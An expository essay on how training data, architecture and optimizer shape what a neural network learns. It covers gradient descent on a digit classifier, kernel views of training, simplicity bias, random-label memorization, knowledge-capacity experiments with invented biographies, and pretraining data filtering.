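# Training data and optimization as the source of a neural network's knowledge

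## What the builder specifies and what training finds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Builders choose the function's general form, gather examples of the behaviour they want, and choose a measure of error. Instead of setting the weights by hand, they use a procedure called training to adjust them in small steps until the error is low. Networks trained this way can recognise objects in photographs, play Go better than any human and write fluent prose. Their builders can inspect every weight but, in nearly all cases, cannot explain how the weights produce the behaviour.

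The ability to build a capable network may lie in the choices made before training. If so, a full account of how the trained weights store the network's knowledge would add little to that ability. Alternatively, such an account might let people build networks they can't build now.

### A network that reads digits

In a standard teaching example, a network identifies which digit, from 0 to 9, appears in a grey image of handwriting, 28 pixels by 28. The network takes in 784 brightness values, one for each pixel. Each of 30 intermediate units, called hidden neurons, multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Ten output units, one for each digit, do the same with the 30 results, and the unit with the highest number gives the answer. The weights and constants add up to 23,860 numbers to set. They start out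 random, and the untrained network does no better than guessing.

Training needs a quantity to lower, the objective. A common choice is the average squared error,

$$C = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x \lVert y(x) - a \rVert^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of training images, $a$ is the list of ten outputs for the image $x$, and $y(x)$ is the list the builder wants, with a 1 in the place of the correct digit and 0 elsewhere. It might seem more natural to count the misread images. But a tiny change in one weight usually leaves that count exactly where it was, and so gives no hint about which way to move.

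The squared error $C$ changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a gradient $\nabla C$, the list of rates at which $C$ changes with each weight. For a small change $\Delta w$ in the weights, $\Delta C \approx \nabla C \cdot \Delta w$. The program sets $\Delta w = -\eta \nabla C$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number called the learning rate. Then $\Delta C \approx -\eta \lVert \nabla C \rVert^2$, which is never positive, so each step lowers the error if it is small enough for the approximation to hold. This procedure is called gradient descent, and a rule like this for changing the weights is called an optimizer. In practice the program estimates the gradient from a few images at a time, say ten, and goes through its 50,000 training images repeatedly.

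The whole program is 74 lines of Python. In one run with a learning rate of 3, the network's best accuracy was 95.42 percent on 10,000 test images, written by people whose handwriting was not in the training data. With 100 hidden neurons instead of 30, accuracy rose to 96.59 percent. With a learning rate of 100, it stayed near 10 percent, which is chance. The program doesn't indicate in advance which learning rates will work, so people usually try several.

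The training recipe consists of the data, the objective, the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the optimizer and its settings, and the amount of computation. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe any deep learning system by nearly the same list: architecture, data, task and learning rule. They see complexity, rather than opacity, as the obstacle to a theory, because nothing on the list is hidden and an experimenter can record every weight and gradient during training.

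Language models follow the same plan. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a single short Python file containing everything needed to train a miniature GPT, the type of model behind today's chatbots, without outside machine-learning libraries. The model has about 4,000 weights. It trains for 1,000 steps on a list of personal names and then prints twenty invented ones. Karpathy describes the file as "the complete algorithm" and everything else as "just efficiency". That seems fair for the core of the method, though at large scale efficiency determines what anyone can afford to train.

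### Recipe, dynamics and encoding

A person might understand three things about the digit classifier: its recipe, its training dynamics, and its encoding. The recipe is the 74 lines and the images. The dynamics are what happens between the random start and the finished weights. Understanding them would explain why the network classifies 91 percent of test images correctly after a single pass through the data but then improves so slowly, and why a large learning rate wrecks it. The encoding is how the finished weights and the activity they produce hold the network's knowledge of digits. One hidden neuron might respond to the upper-left curve of a 0 and another to the upper-right curve, but nothing in the recipe requires the network to work that way.

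Different researchers study the dynamics and the encoding. Simon and colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for a mathematical theory of the training process, which they compare to physics. They compare mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the internal mechanisms of trained networks, to biology. They concede that practitioners still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. So when people say that builders understand the recipe, they usually mean that builders know what each line does and which settings have worked before, not why those settings work.

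### A strong claim and a moderate one

James Betker's *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023) states the strong form of the claim. In almost a year at OpenAI, Betker had trained a great many generative models. He reported that sufficiently large models of different designs come to behave the same way if they train on the same data for long enough, and that image generators with quite different architectures produced the same images. He concluded that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and not by its architecture, settings or optimizer. On his view, the name of a commercial chatbot refers to a dataset, and the weights are incidental.

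Betker's post is a few paragraphs long and contains no measurements, and it would take controlled experiments to settle whether different architectures really do converge. Even if his observation is right, it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws, because it applies only to models with enough weights and enough training time. The digit classifier with a learning rate of 100 has exactly the same data as the successful one and never does better than chance. At most, the dataset determines behaviour among recipes that work, and finding such a recipe is a large part of the builder's job. Betker partly concedes this when he calls everything besides the data a means of delivering computation efficiently, since a more efficient means gives a builder with a limited budget a better model.

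Betker's formulation also leaves out the objective. The same images of digits can be used to train a network to recognize digits or to draw them, depending on the objective. His examples are all generative models, whose objective is to imitate the data, so the omission is easy to miss.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes a more moderate claim: developers only need to design the training process; they do not need to understand the mechanisms a network learns, and almost never do. Most of the 29 researchers who wrote the paper study these mechanisms, so they had no motive to play them down. But they present the claim in their introduction as common knowledge, not as a finding.

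To say that builders can do without an account of the encoding is one thing. To say that such an account would add little is another, and Sharkey and colleagues do not say it. They name improved network design among the goals of their field, and they list ways in which interpretability might get there:

- Researchers could trace a model's outputs back to particular training examples and use the result to choose better data.
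- They could match sudden drops in error during training to the appearance of new abilities.
- They could find the components that contribute to a task and train only those.
- They could design components that tend to learn computations people already understand.

Most items on this list are conditional, but the list shows where the disagreement lies. The record so far makes it hard to deny that people can build capable networks without reading them. It is still an open question whether reading them would help much.

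### Short recipes and long networks

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a general reason to think that it would not help much, at least for now. They wrote with neuroscience in mind, but their argument is about artificial networks first. It starts from the premise that people can only use compact descriptions, which let them produce variants of an idea and apply them to new problems. The code that defines and trains an image recogniser has fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it, but the trained network consists of millions of weights.

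Lillicrap and Kording think that whether the trained network also has a compact description, one not yet found, depends on the task. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a policy of three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. They estimate that the reasonably likely games alone number about $10^{1600}$, and a rule that excluded half of them would still leave about $10^{1599.7}$. They describe the rules of good Go play as heavy-tailed, meaning that the rules left out of any short list still carry a lot of information about how to play better. A network that plays Go well reflects that complexity.

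Lillicrap and Kording find the same pattern in attempts to shrink networks. When they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed versions were no easier to read. Even networks for handwritten digits were hard to translate into a readable form. They argue that this is because much of the world consists of particular facts that don't follow from any general principle. An adult knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. To have this knowledge, a network has to store these facts, and a full description of the network has to list them.

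This picture is plausible, but there are at least three problems with using it to show that builders would have little use for an account of the encoding.

The first concerns the length of the recipe. Grace Lindsay, in her review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), notes that describing a network by its architecture, objective and learning algorithm leaves out the dataset, which is not compact. The digit classifier's 50,000 training images contain about 39 million pixel values, over a thousand times the number of weights. Karpathy's file is short partly because it downloads its list of names from elsewhere. If length were the measure, the trained digit classifier would be a shorter description of itself than its recipe is. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the data in any straightforward sense. Their argument is probably better put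 as a claim that the part the builder has to think up is short, and that the builder can point to the rest without understanding it.

The second problem is that a long program may still be compressible. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) formalizes the difference between length and incompressibility. It treats having an algorithm as a strong form of explainability and requires the algorithm to be much shorter than the program that implements it, with a bound $f(n)$ that grows more slowly than the program's size $n$. Most programs have no such description. But trained networks are far from typical programs, because gradient descent produced them from structured data, so what holds for most programs doesn't settle whether these networks have a short description. Lillicrap and Kording call their view a conjecture and allow that someone may eventually understand an ImageNet network in a meaningful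 way, or prove that nobody can.

The third problem, which matters most for builders, is that a description can be useful without being complete. Even if nobody can ever write down everything a network knows about balloons, an engineer might still discover that one part of the network does nothing, or that information gets lost between two layers, and change the architecture accordingly. Lillicrap and Kording judged in 2019 that the methods of the day were far from giving practitioners enough understanding to improve their networks. Unlike an argument about compressibility, that judgment depends on the state of the field and can go out of date.

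### What it means to be able to build

Much of the disagreement turns on what "able to build" means. There are at least four tests, and they demand different things.

- Copying a model. Anyone who duplicates the file with the 23,860 numbers has the digit classifier. This takes no understanding of the recipe or of the encoding.
- Reproducing a model by training. This takes the recipe, the data and the computing power. A second run from a different random start gives different weights and roughly the same accuracy, so the builder reproduces the ability and not the particular numbers.
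- Improving a model. The builder has to find a change to the recipe that gives better results, or the same results for less. Going from 30 hidden neurons to 100 was such a change, and it took only a guess and a second run.
- Writing a model without training. Someone would have to choose the 23,860 numbers directly, from knowledge of what each should do.

Only the last test plainly requires an account of the encoding. Lillicrap and Kording imagine an "intermediate language" in which people could describe how trained networks work, and they suggest that a useful one would let programmers construct a strong image recogniser or Go player directly. What a full reading of the weights would allow is a question for the work on hand-written networks. They also say that someone given a trained ImageNet network, with no idea how it learned, can do little with it beyond the task it already performs,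 whereas the recipe of learning rules, architecture and objective helps with all sorts of later changes. This is surely right, but it compares the recipe with the weights alone. For improvement, the relevant comparison is between a builder who has only the recipe and one who also understands what it produced.

So the claim is easiest to test by looking at how networks are improved. It gains support if builders keep making better networks by changing data, objectives and scale without knowing how the networks encode what they learn, and if ability passes from one model to another without anyone inspecting the weights. Evidence against it would be a case where someone studies what a trained network computes, uses the findings to change the architecture or training, and beats the alternatives with the same resources. The findings must have led to the change, since researchers sometimes explain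 a successful change only after the fact. It would also help to know whether trial and error would soon have found the same change.

Some ways of inspecting a network require no idea of what it knows. Lillicrap and Kording observe that engineers routinely plot unit activity and gradient sizes to see whether learning has stalled, which is inspection of the dynamics. Betker's strong claim is easier to refute than the moderate claim that builders need only the recipe. Two large, fully trained networks that had the same data but behaved differently because of their objective or architecture would refute Betker's claim, but the moderate one could still be true.

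The evidence includes mathematical theory about how gradient descent turns examples into weights, and controlled experiments in which researchers change the data, objective, architecture, optimizer or size and hold the rest fixed. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, provides evidence about how much ability can be transferred without access to the weights, and companies now accuse one another of doing it. In a smaller body of work, people wrote or edited a network's weights by hand. Case histories describe architectures that researchers improved after looking inside a network, and training methods that use a model's internals. Theories of the training process may offer another route to better training recipes. Surveys help show whether the successes in the case histories are typical.

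## How theory says training turns examples into weights

Gradient descent lowers an error that is a sum over training examples. The gradient is therefore also a sum, so each step adds one contribution from every example to the weights. In a model with two weights, these contributions are easy to calculate by hand.

### A model with two weights

The model has no hidden units. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the products, so its prediction for an input $x$ is the dot product $w \cdot x$. It has two training examples, the input (1,0) with label 2 and the input (1,1) with label 3. If the error is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

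$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)\, x_i .$$

At each step, every example adds its input to the weights, multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$ and by the shortfall, which is the label minus the current prediction. Suppose the inputs are (1,0) and (1,1), with labels 2 and 3. From weights (0,0), the shortfalls are 2 and 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.2 times the first input and 0.3 times the second, giving weights of (0.5, 0.3). The shortfalls are now 1.5 and 2.2, and the next step brings the weights to (0.87, 0.52). Eventually the weights settle at (2,1), where both predictions are right. These trained weights are the sum of the two inputs.

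For a new input, say (1,2), the model predicts 2 + 2 = 4. We can get the same number without the weights by comparing the new input with each training input and adding up the results. The dot product of (1,2) with the first training input is 1, and with the second it is 3. Each training input has a coefficient of 1, so the prediction is 1 + 3 = 4.

Even in this tiny model, an example's influence depends on the other examples. If the second label is 5 instead of 3, training ends at (2,3), and the prediction for (1,2) rises from 4 to 8. The coefficients become −1 and 3, so the first example's coefficient changes sign even though its label is still 2. The second input has a 1 in both places, so its larger label pushes both weights up, and contributions from the first example pull the first weight back down.

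Suppose the inputs have a third number that is always 0 in training, so that they are (1,0,0) and (1,1,0). Each training step adds multiples of these inputs to the weights, so the third weight never changes from its starting value. With the original labels, a model whose third weight starts at 0 and one whose third weight starts at 7 both fit the training examples perfectly, but for the new input (1,2,1) the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 11. The training data gives no reason to prefer either answer, and the difference comes entirely from the starting value.

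### The same sum in a deep network

In a deep network, the effect of one weight on the output depends on the other weights, so an example no longer contributes its input. It contributes the gradient of the network's output on that input. A small step changes the output $f(x)$ for any input $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \sum_i L'_i \, K_w(x, x_i), \qquad K_w(x,x_i) = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x_i),$$

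where $L'_i$ is the rate at which the error on example $i$ changes with the output for it. For squared error, this is the output minus the label. The quantity $K_w$ is large when the weight changes that raise the output on $x_i$ also raise it on $x$. Two sevens in similar handwriting probably have a high $K_w$, so a step that corrects one tends to correct the other.

Mathematicians call this kind of similarity function a kernel. A kernel machine is a model that predicts by measuring how similar a new input is to each stored training example, multiplying each similarity by a coefficient, and adding the results. In the model with two weights, the gradient of the output is the input itself, so the kernel is the dot product and never changes. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) show in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that the formula is exact for such linear models, even with steps of ordinary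 size.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave $K_w$ its usual name and worked out what happens to it as a network's layers become infinitely wide. At ordinary widths, the kernel is random at the start and changes during training. In the infinite limit, it converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the spread of the starting weights, and the nonlinearity (the function each unit applies to its sum), and it stays the same throughout training. So in an infinitely wide network, as in the model with two weights, the builder's choices fix the measure of similarity in advance and the data determine the coefficients.

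For squared error, Jacot and colleagues can write down the whole course of training:

$$f_t = f^* + e^{-t\Pi}(f_0 - f^*).$$

Here $f_0$ is the untrained network's function, $f^*$ is the target, and $\Pi$ is an operator built from the kernel and the training inputs. The gap between network and target splits into components, each shrinking exponentially at its own rate. Components that match the kernel's strongest patterns shrink fastest. This is a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slower components, which may be mostly noise. The proof covers fully connected networks with smooth nonlinearities and a particular scaling of the weights. In numerical tests, some on handwritten digits, wide networks behaved much as the limit predicts.

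### Domingos's theorem

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, dropped the assumption of infinite width. His theorem concerns any model whose output is differentiable in its weights, trained by gradient descent on an error that is a differentiable sum over examples. As the learning rate goes to zero, the trained model approaches

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x,x_i) + b, \qquad K(x,x_i) = \int \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x_i)\, dt .$$

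The integral runs along the path that the weights take during training, so Domingos calls $K$ the path kernel. The term $b$ is the untrained model's output on $x$, and $a_i$ is an average of $-L'_i$ along the path that counts moments more when the model treats $x$ and $x_i$ as similar. The proof adds up the change in output over all the steps, then multiplies and divides each example's total by its path kernel. Domingos extends the result to training on random batches. He thinks it probably holds for other variants of gradient descent too, but doesn't prove it.

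He concludes from this that the weights are a superposition of the training examples, and that a deep network predicts by matching a new input against all of them at once. In his view, deep learning relies on features that the architecture defines in advance and doesn't discover new representations of the data. Builders put their knowledge of the problem into the architecture, which shapes the kernel. If all this were right, there would be little to discover in the weights beyond the data and the architecture, and the case for the recipe would be very strong.

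The formula is too weak to support those conclusions. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed coefficient for each training example, but Domingos concedes that his $a_i$ and $b$ depend on the new input $x$. Courtois and colleagues find this dependence difficult to interpret and prefer to leave the result as a sum over examples and moments of training. They point out, more modestly, that the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. They also replace the infinitely small steps with real ones, which adds an error term on the order of $\sum_k \eta_k^2$, the sum of the squared learning rates. In one of their tests, with 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, that sum is 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee a small error, though the actual error may have been small.

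A more serious objection is that the kernel depends on the path, and the path depends on the data. In the model with two weights, we can calculate the dot products before training starts, but we can calculate a deep network's path kernel only by training the network first. What the network learns may therefore lie in $K$ as much as in the coefficients. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show that deep networks use only predefined features. The formula for the output is predefined, but its gradients change whenever the weights do. Jacot and colleagues note that, as width grows, each hidden unit's activity changes less during training, although the units' combined change still matters. So Domingos's picture fits best in the limit of infinite width, which real networks don't reach. Simon and colleagues list the learning of structured internal representations among the main phenomena a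 theory of deep learning must explain. The theorem is compatible with any amount of such learning, because $K$ can include its effects.

Courtois and colleagues tested how well trained networks generalize beyond their examples. They gave a network the outline of a connected shape and trained it to fill in the shape. A simple rule can do this by counting the outline pixels passed so far along each row and filling wherever the count is odd. The network reached almost 100 percent accuracy on shapes like those in training but failed on shapes that differed too much from them. In one such case, its answer overlapped with the correct one by only 51 percent. For a one-dimensional version of the task, the researchers worked out by hand weights that make a network follow the rule exactly. Despite heavy tuning, narrow versions of that network reached such a solution only when training started very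 close to one.

They take this as support for Domingos, but his theorem applies equally to the run that started close to the solution and to the ones that failed, so it can't explain the difference between them. The experiment does show that the recipe can fail to find good weights even when they exist and agree with every training example.

### What the data leave open

The third weight in the small model is an example of a general problem. Consider a task with three yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have eight possible combinations. If the training data contain the answers for six of them, four functions fit the data perfectly, one for each way of answering the remaining two. For each unseen combination, half of those functions output yes. If all four are equally likely to be correct, no learning method can be expected to do better than random guessing on the unseen combinations.

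David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 makes the same point for binary classification in general. In the version given by Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learner averages 50 percent accuracy on unseen examples when all possible problems count equally. To do better on the problems people care about, a learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some of the functions that fit the data over others.

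Many people have concluded that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. Goldblum and colleagues disagree, because real problems are nothing like a uniform draw from all possible ones. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Almost all strings are close to incompressible: at most one in 1,024 can be shortened by 11 bits or more. Real datasets compress well, so a single preference for simple functions can serve for many of them. The benefit shows up in a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

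$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Here $R(h)$ is the expected error of the function $h$ on new data, $\hat{R}(h)$ is its error on $n$ training examples, and $K(h)$ is essentially the length in bits of the shortest program for $h$. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. This is important because large networks can fit even random labels, so we can't infer much about how they generalize from how many functions they could represent. The bound is consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's view that trained networks have no compact description, because a description that is short compared with the number of examples can still be far too long for a person to read.

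To test how general the preference for simplicity is, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into an image, with one pixel per column. They then trained small convolutional networks on these images. Such networks suit photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated. The networks still performed well, and a bound of the kind above nearly matched their test error. The preference also exists before training. When the researchers used copies of GPT-2, an older language model, with random weights to generate sequences of ten binary symbols, simple sequences came up exponentially more often than complex ones.

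The data also don't determine how a network encodes what it learns. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies whether a network recovers the hidden variables behind its data, such as the board position behind a list of moves. Many internal representations fit the data equally well, so the paper assumes a learner that also minimizes a certain measure of complexity. For a single task, solving it directly is no more complex by this measure than computing the hidden variables first. With enough tasks that become simpler once the hidden variables are known, computing the variables once and reusing them is less complex overall. The result is sensitive to the network's architecture, and it doesn't establish whether gradient descent on a real network behaves like this learner.

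### Searching without gradients

If the preference for simple functions doesn't come from the data, it must come from another part of the training setup. A common view is that it comes from gradient descent. One way to test this is to train networks without gradient descent.

A network can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones. In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) fitted small networks to 11 training examples while deliberately training them to fail on five test examples. Ordinary training doesn't end up at solutions like these. To find out whether gradients are the reason, the researchers tried two methods that don't use them. One, which they call guess-and-check, redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. The other is a search that changes the weights without computing gradients. On training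 sets small enough for these methods to be practical, test accuracy was comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent, the usual version of gradient descent, which works on small batches. They concluded that the tendency to generalize does not depend strongly on the optimizer.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* had already suggested this with a larger network. The paper compared 13 methods of training one image classifier, 11 of them gradient-based. All 13 resulting networks generalized far better than a linear model, though not equally well.

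In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture. They gave networks random weights, computed their outputs over a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting functions, for example by how quickly the output fluctuated. Networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero, almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With sine or tanh nonlinearities, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Adding units to each layer made no difference. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, made the functions simpler.

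Not all neural networks have a preference for simplicity. Teney and colleagues built one without it. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was useless in practice. They report that the results of Chiang and colleagues disappear when this network replaces the original.

The preference can also be wrong for the task. Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of integers by the remainder left when their sum is divided by a fixed number. On the harder versions, the ReLU network fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new lists. Some networks with other nonlinearities succeeded after the researchers tuned a constant that scales the input to each nonlinearity. In another experiment, each training image showed a digit next to a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the label. The networks relied on the colour when the constant was small, and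 much more on the digit when it was moderate. These networks were small, but the same data clearly led them to different functions.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the guess-and-check result. Suppose a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$ has weights drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit $n$ training examples. If a smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, explains the data, the large network's probability of error on new data is at most $wdWD/n$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because a large network can compute nearly the same function as the small one in exponentially many ways, so networks that do this outnumber those that fit the examples but generalize badly. A network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep has about nine million weights, but if a network 10 wide and 2 deep explains the data, $wdWD$ is only 200,000. The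 result still holds when some of the labels are corrupted.

Gradient descent may still matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* examines matrix factorization, a simple stand-in for a neural network that allows exact proofs. There, guess-and-check generalizes worse as width grows and is provably inferior to gradient descent, though it improves with depth. Madhow and Wang's bound also gets weaker as $W$ grows. Real networks are wide, so gradient descent may well add a useful bias of its own. Teney and colleagues say their findings don't rule this out.

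### What comes from the data, the architecture and the optimizer

The data rule out most functions. In the small model, they fixed two weights completely and left the third unchanged. The architecture largely determines which of the remaining functions are common and which are rare, and it shapes the kernel, which describes how one example affects the prediction for another. The optimizer's clearest contribution is finding a solution at all. If an untrained digit classifier's answers were independent random guesses, guess-and-check would need about ten billion draws to fit ten images. The optimizer also includes the starting weights, which determine whatever the examples don't constrain, and it probably adds a further preference, though the size of that preference is unsettled.

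This division counts against Betker's claim that the dataset alone determines behaviour, although he was writing about much larger models, trained for longer. It is easier to reconcile with the moderate claim that builders need only the recipe. Teney and colleagues chose better nonlinearities by studying what untrained networks compute, without explaining how trained ones store their knowledge. Goldblum and colleagues give an argument for trial and error. Suppose a builder picks the best of 100 million candidate models by their accuracy on 20,000 held-out examples. With probability above 99 percent, the winner's accuracy on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out accuracy, so the builder can trust the comparison without understanding any of the candidates. But someone has to think of the candidates and pay to train them. Theory has begun to help with narrower choices,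 such as learning rates, and an understanding of trained networks might suggest which candidates are worth trying.

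## Experiments that change the data or the objective

To find out what the data contribute to a trained network, researchers can change the data, keep the architecture and training settings fixed, and compare the results. They can test the objective the same way.

### True labels and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. In one copy, they replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labeled a truck. They then trained standard image classifiers on both copies with the same learning rate and other settings. Nothing in a photograph predicts a random label, so a network can fit such labels only by memorizing them.

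The networks did exactly that. The table gives accuracies in percent, all without the usual devices for discouraging memorization. Guessing would score 10.

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
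| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |

The networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit the random labels than the true ones. They also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories.

Zhang and colleagues found that training on random labels went smoothly and left almost no training error. This was surprising because a standard explanation of why networks generalize had been that they can, in effect, compute only fairly simple functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, that explanation predicts a high training error on random labels.

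The result fits better with a preference for simple functions than with an inability to compute complex ones. Describing 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, so any function $h$ that fits them all has a $K(h)$ of roughly that size or more. With $n = 50{,}000$, the square root in the bound from Goldblum and colleagues is then about 1.07, which is an error rate above 100 percent, so the bound guarantees nothing. True labels may have a much shorter description, in which case the same bound can be informative about the same network.

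### One fact in several wordings

Much smaller changes to the data can also determine whether a network learns something usable. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person from stock sentences and trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on these biographies from scratch. Then they fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had seen the biographies of this second half but no questions about them, and because the people were invented, it could not have learned the answers from any other source.

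With one biography per person, the model reproduced the biographies almost perfectly after 540 passes but answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. Its best score was 33 percent, on birth dates, which always came right after the name in these biographies. A model with 682 million weights also failed after 1,350 passes. Accuracy rose to 96.6 percent with five biographies per person that gave the same facts in different words and shuffled order. The architecture and training settings were the same.

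Allen-Zhu and Li also tried the ingredients separately:

- Five differently worded biographies with the sentences in a fixed order gave 41 percent.
- The same six sentences in five different orders gave 70 percent.
- One biography per person gave 86.6 percent if the questions about half of the people were part of the original training instead of coming afterwards.

Varied biographies of some people even improved the answers about others who had only one.

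To explain the effect, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact off the network's last layer at various points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently tied the employer to the earlier facts in the text, which a question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could read nearly every fact as soon as the person's name had appeared.

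This finding about the encoding explains why fine-tuning couldn't fix the first model. But a model builder could have found that rewriting the training text solves the problem just by counting correct answers. The classifiers may be more useful for predicting which facts models will still get wrong. For example, a person's place of work depends entirely on their employer in these data, and the models tended to link it to the employer instead of the person. They also answered questions about place of work least accurately.

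### Two bits per weight

Invented people have another advantage, which is that researchers know exactly how much information the facts contain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this to estimate how much a network can store. They define a model's capacity ratio, in bits per weight, as

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right),$$

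where $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of facts about a person, and $P$ is the number of weights. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ measure how badly the model predicts the names and the facts. They leave out the stock phrases around the facts, which carry no knowledge. Dividing the losses by $\ln 2$ converts them to bits.

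A perfect model has $p_2 = 0$, so it is counted as storing all $\log_2 S_0 \approx 47.6$ bits about each person. It can't predict which person a biography will be about, so its best option on names is to give each of the $N$ names an equal chance, which makes $p_1 = \ln N$. For ten million people, that adds $\log_2 (N_0/N) = \log_2 16 = 4$ bits per person. The total is about 516 million bits, and at 2 bits per weight a model would need about 258 million weights to store them.

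The figure of 2 bits of knowledge per weight comes from GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million weights, trained on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best ratio was consistently at least 2, and no model exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best ratio was about 1. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not lower the ratio, but rounding them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7.

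Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. This inference depends on a rough guess about how many bits of knowledge are in 20.5 billion words of prose. The number of bits per weight also depends on what one counts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per weight for similar models and takes 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

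Allen-Zhu and Li found that a network needs about $B/1.8$ weights to learn a dataset with $B$ bits of knowledge. Builders can use this estimate to plan a network's size without knowing where in the network any fact will be stored.

### Choosing the data

Most real training text is not a clean list of facts. To imitate it, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk, at seven junk tokens for every useful one (a token is a word or part of a word). When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the amount of useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20. The factor fell to 3 with 300 appearances and to 1.3 with 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of every useful biography, much as a web page comes with a domain name, lowered the factor of 20 to 2. The model learned what the marker meant from the data alone.

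The mixture is artificial, and the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to web text. But the result suggests why selecting or labelling data can improve a model without changing the network. DataComp-LM, a public benchmark, uses the same design with real web text. The organizers fix the models and training procedure, and participants compete to choose the best data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used text from that project to test whether removing a subject from the training data would leave a model without knowledge of it. They chose biology that could be relevant to weapons, and trained several models from scratch with the same architecture (6.9 billion weights) and the same amount of text (550 billion tokens). Their simplest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical keywords. This removed 8.42 percent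 of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with questions that had four possible answers. In the harder version, the model had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The unfiltered model scored 36.34 percent and the filtered one scored 24.44 percent, which is about chance. When the models could see all four answers, filtering lowered the score from 42.97 to 35.37 percent. Some of the remaining score may reflect good guessing rather than knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent on the original question set. The researchers had already removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some shortcuts may have remained.

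Other abilities barely changed. The average on four general tests fell from 56.05 to 55.53 percent, and with a more selective filter in the final phase it rose to 57.88 percent. However, the tests are too broad to rule out losses in related areas of biology.

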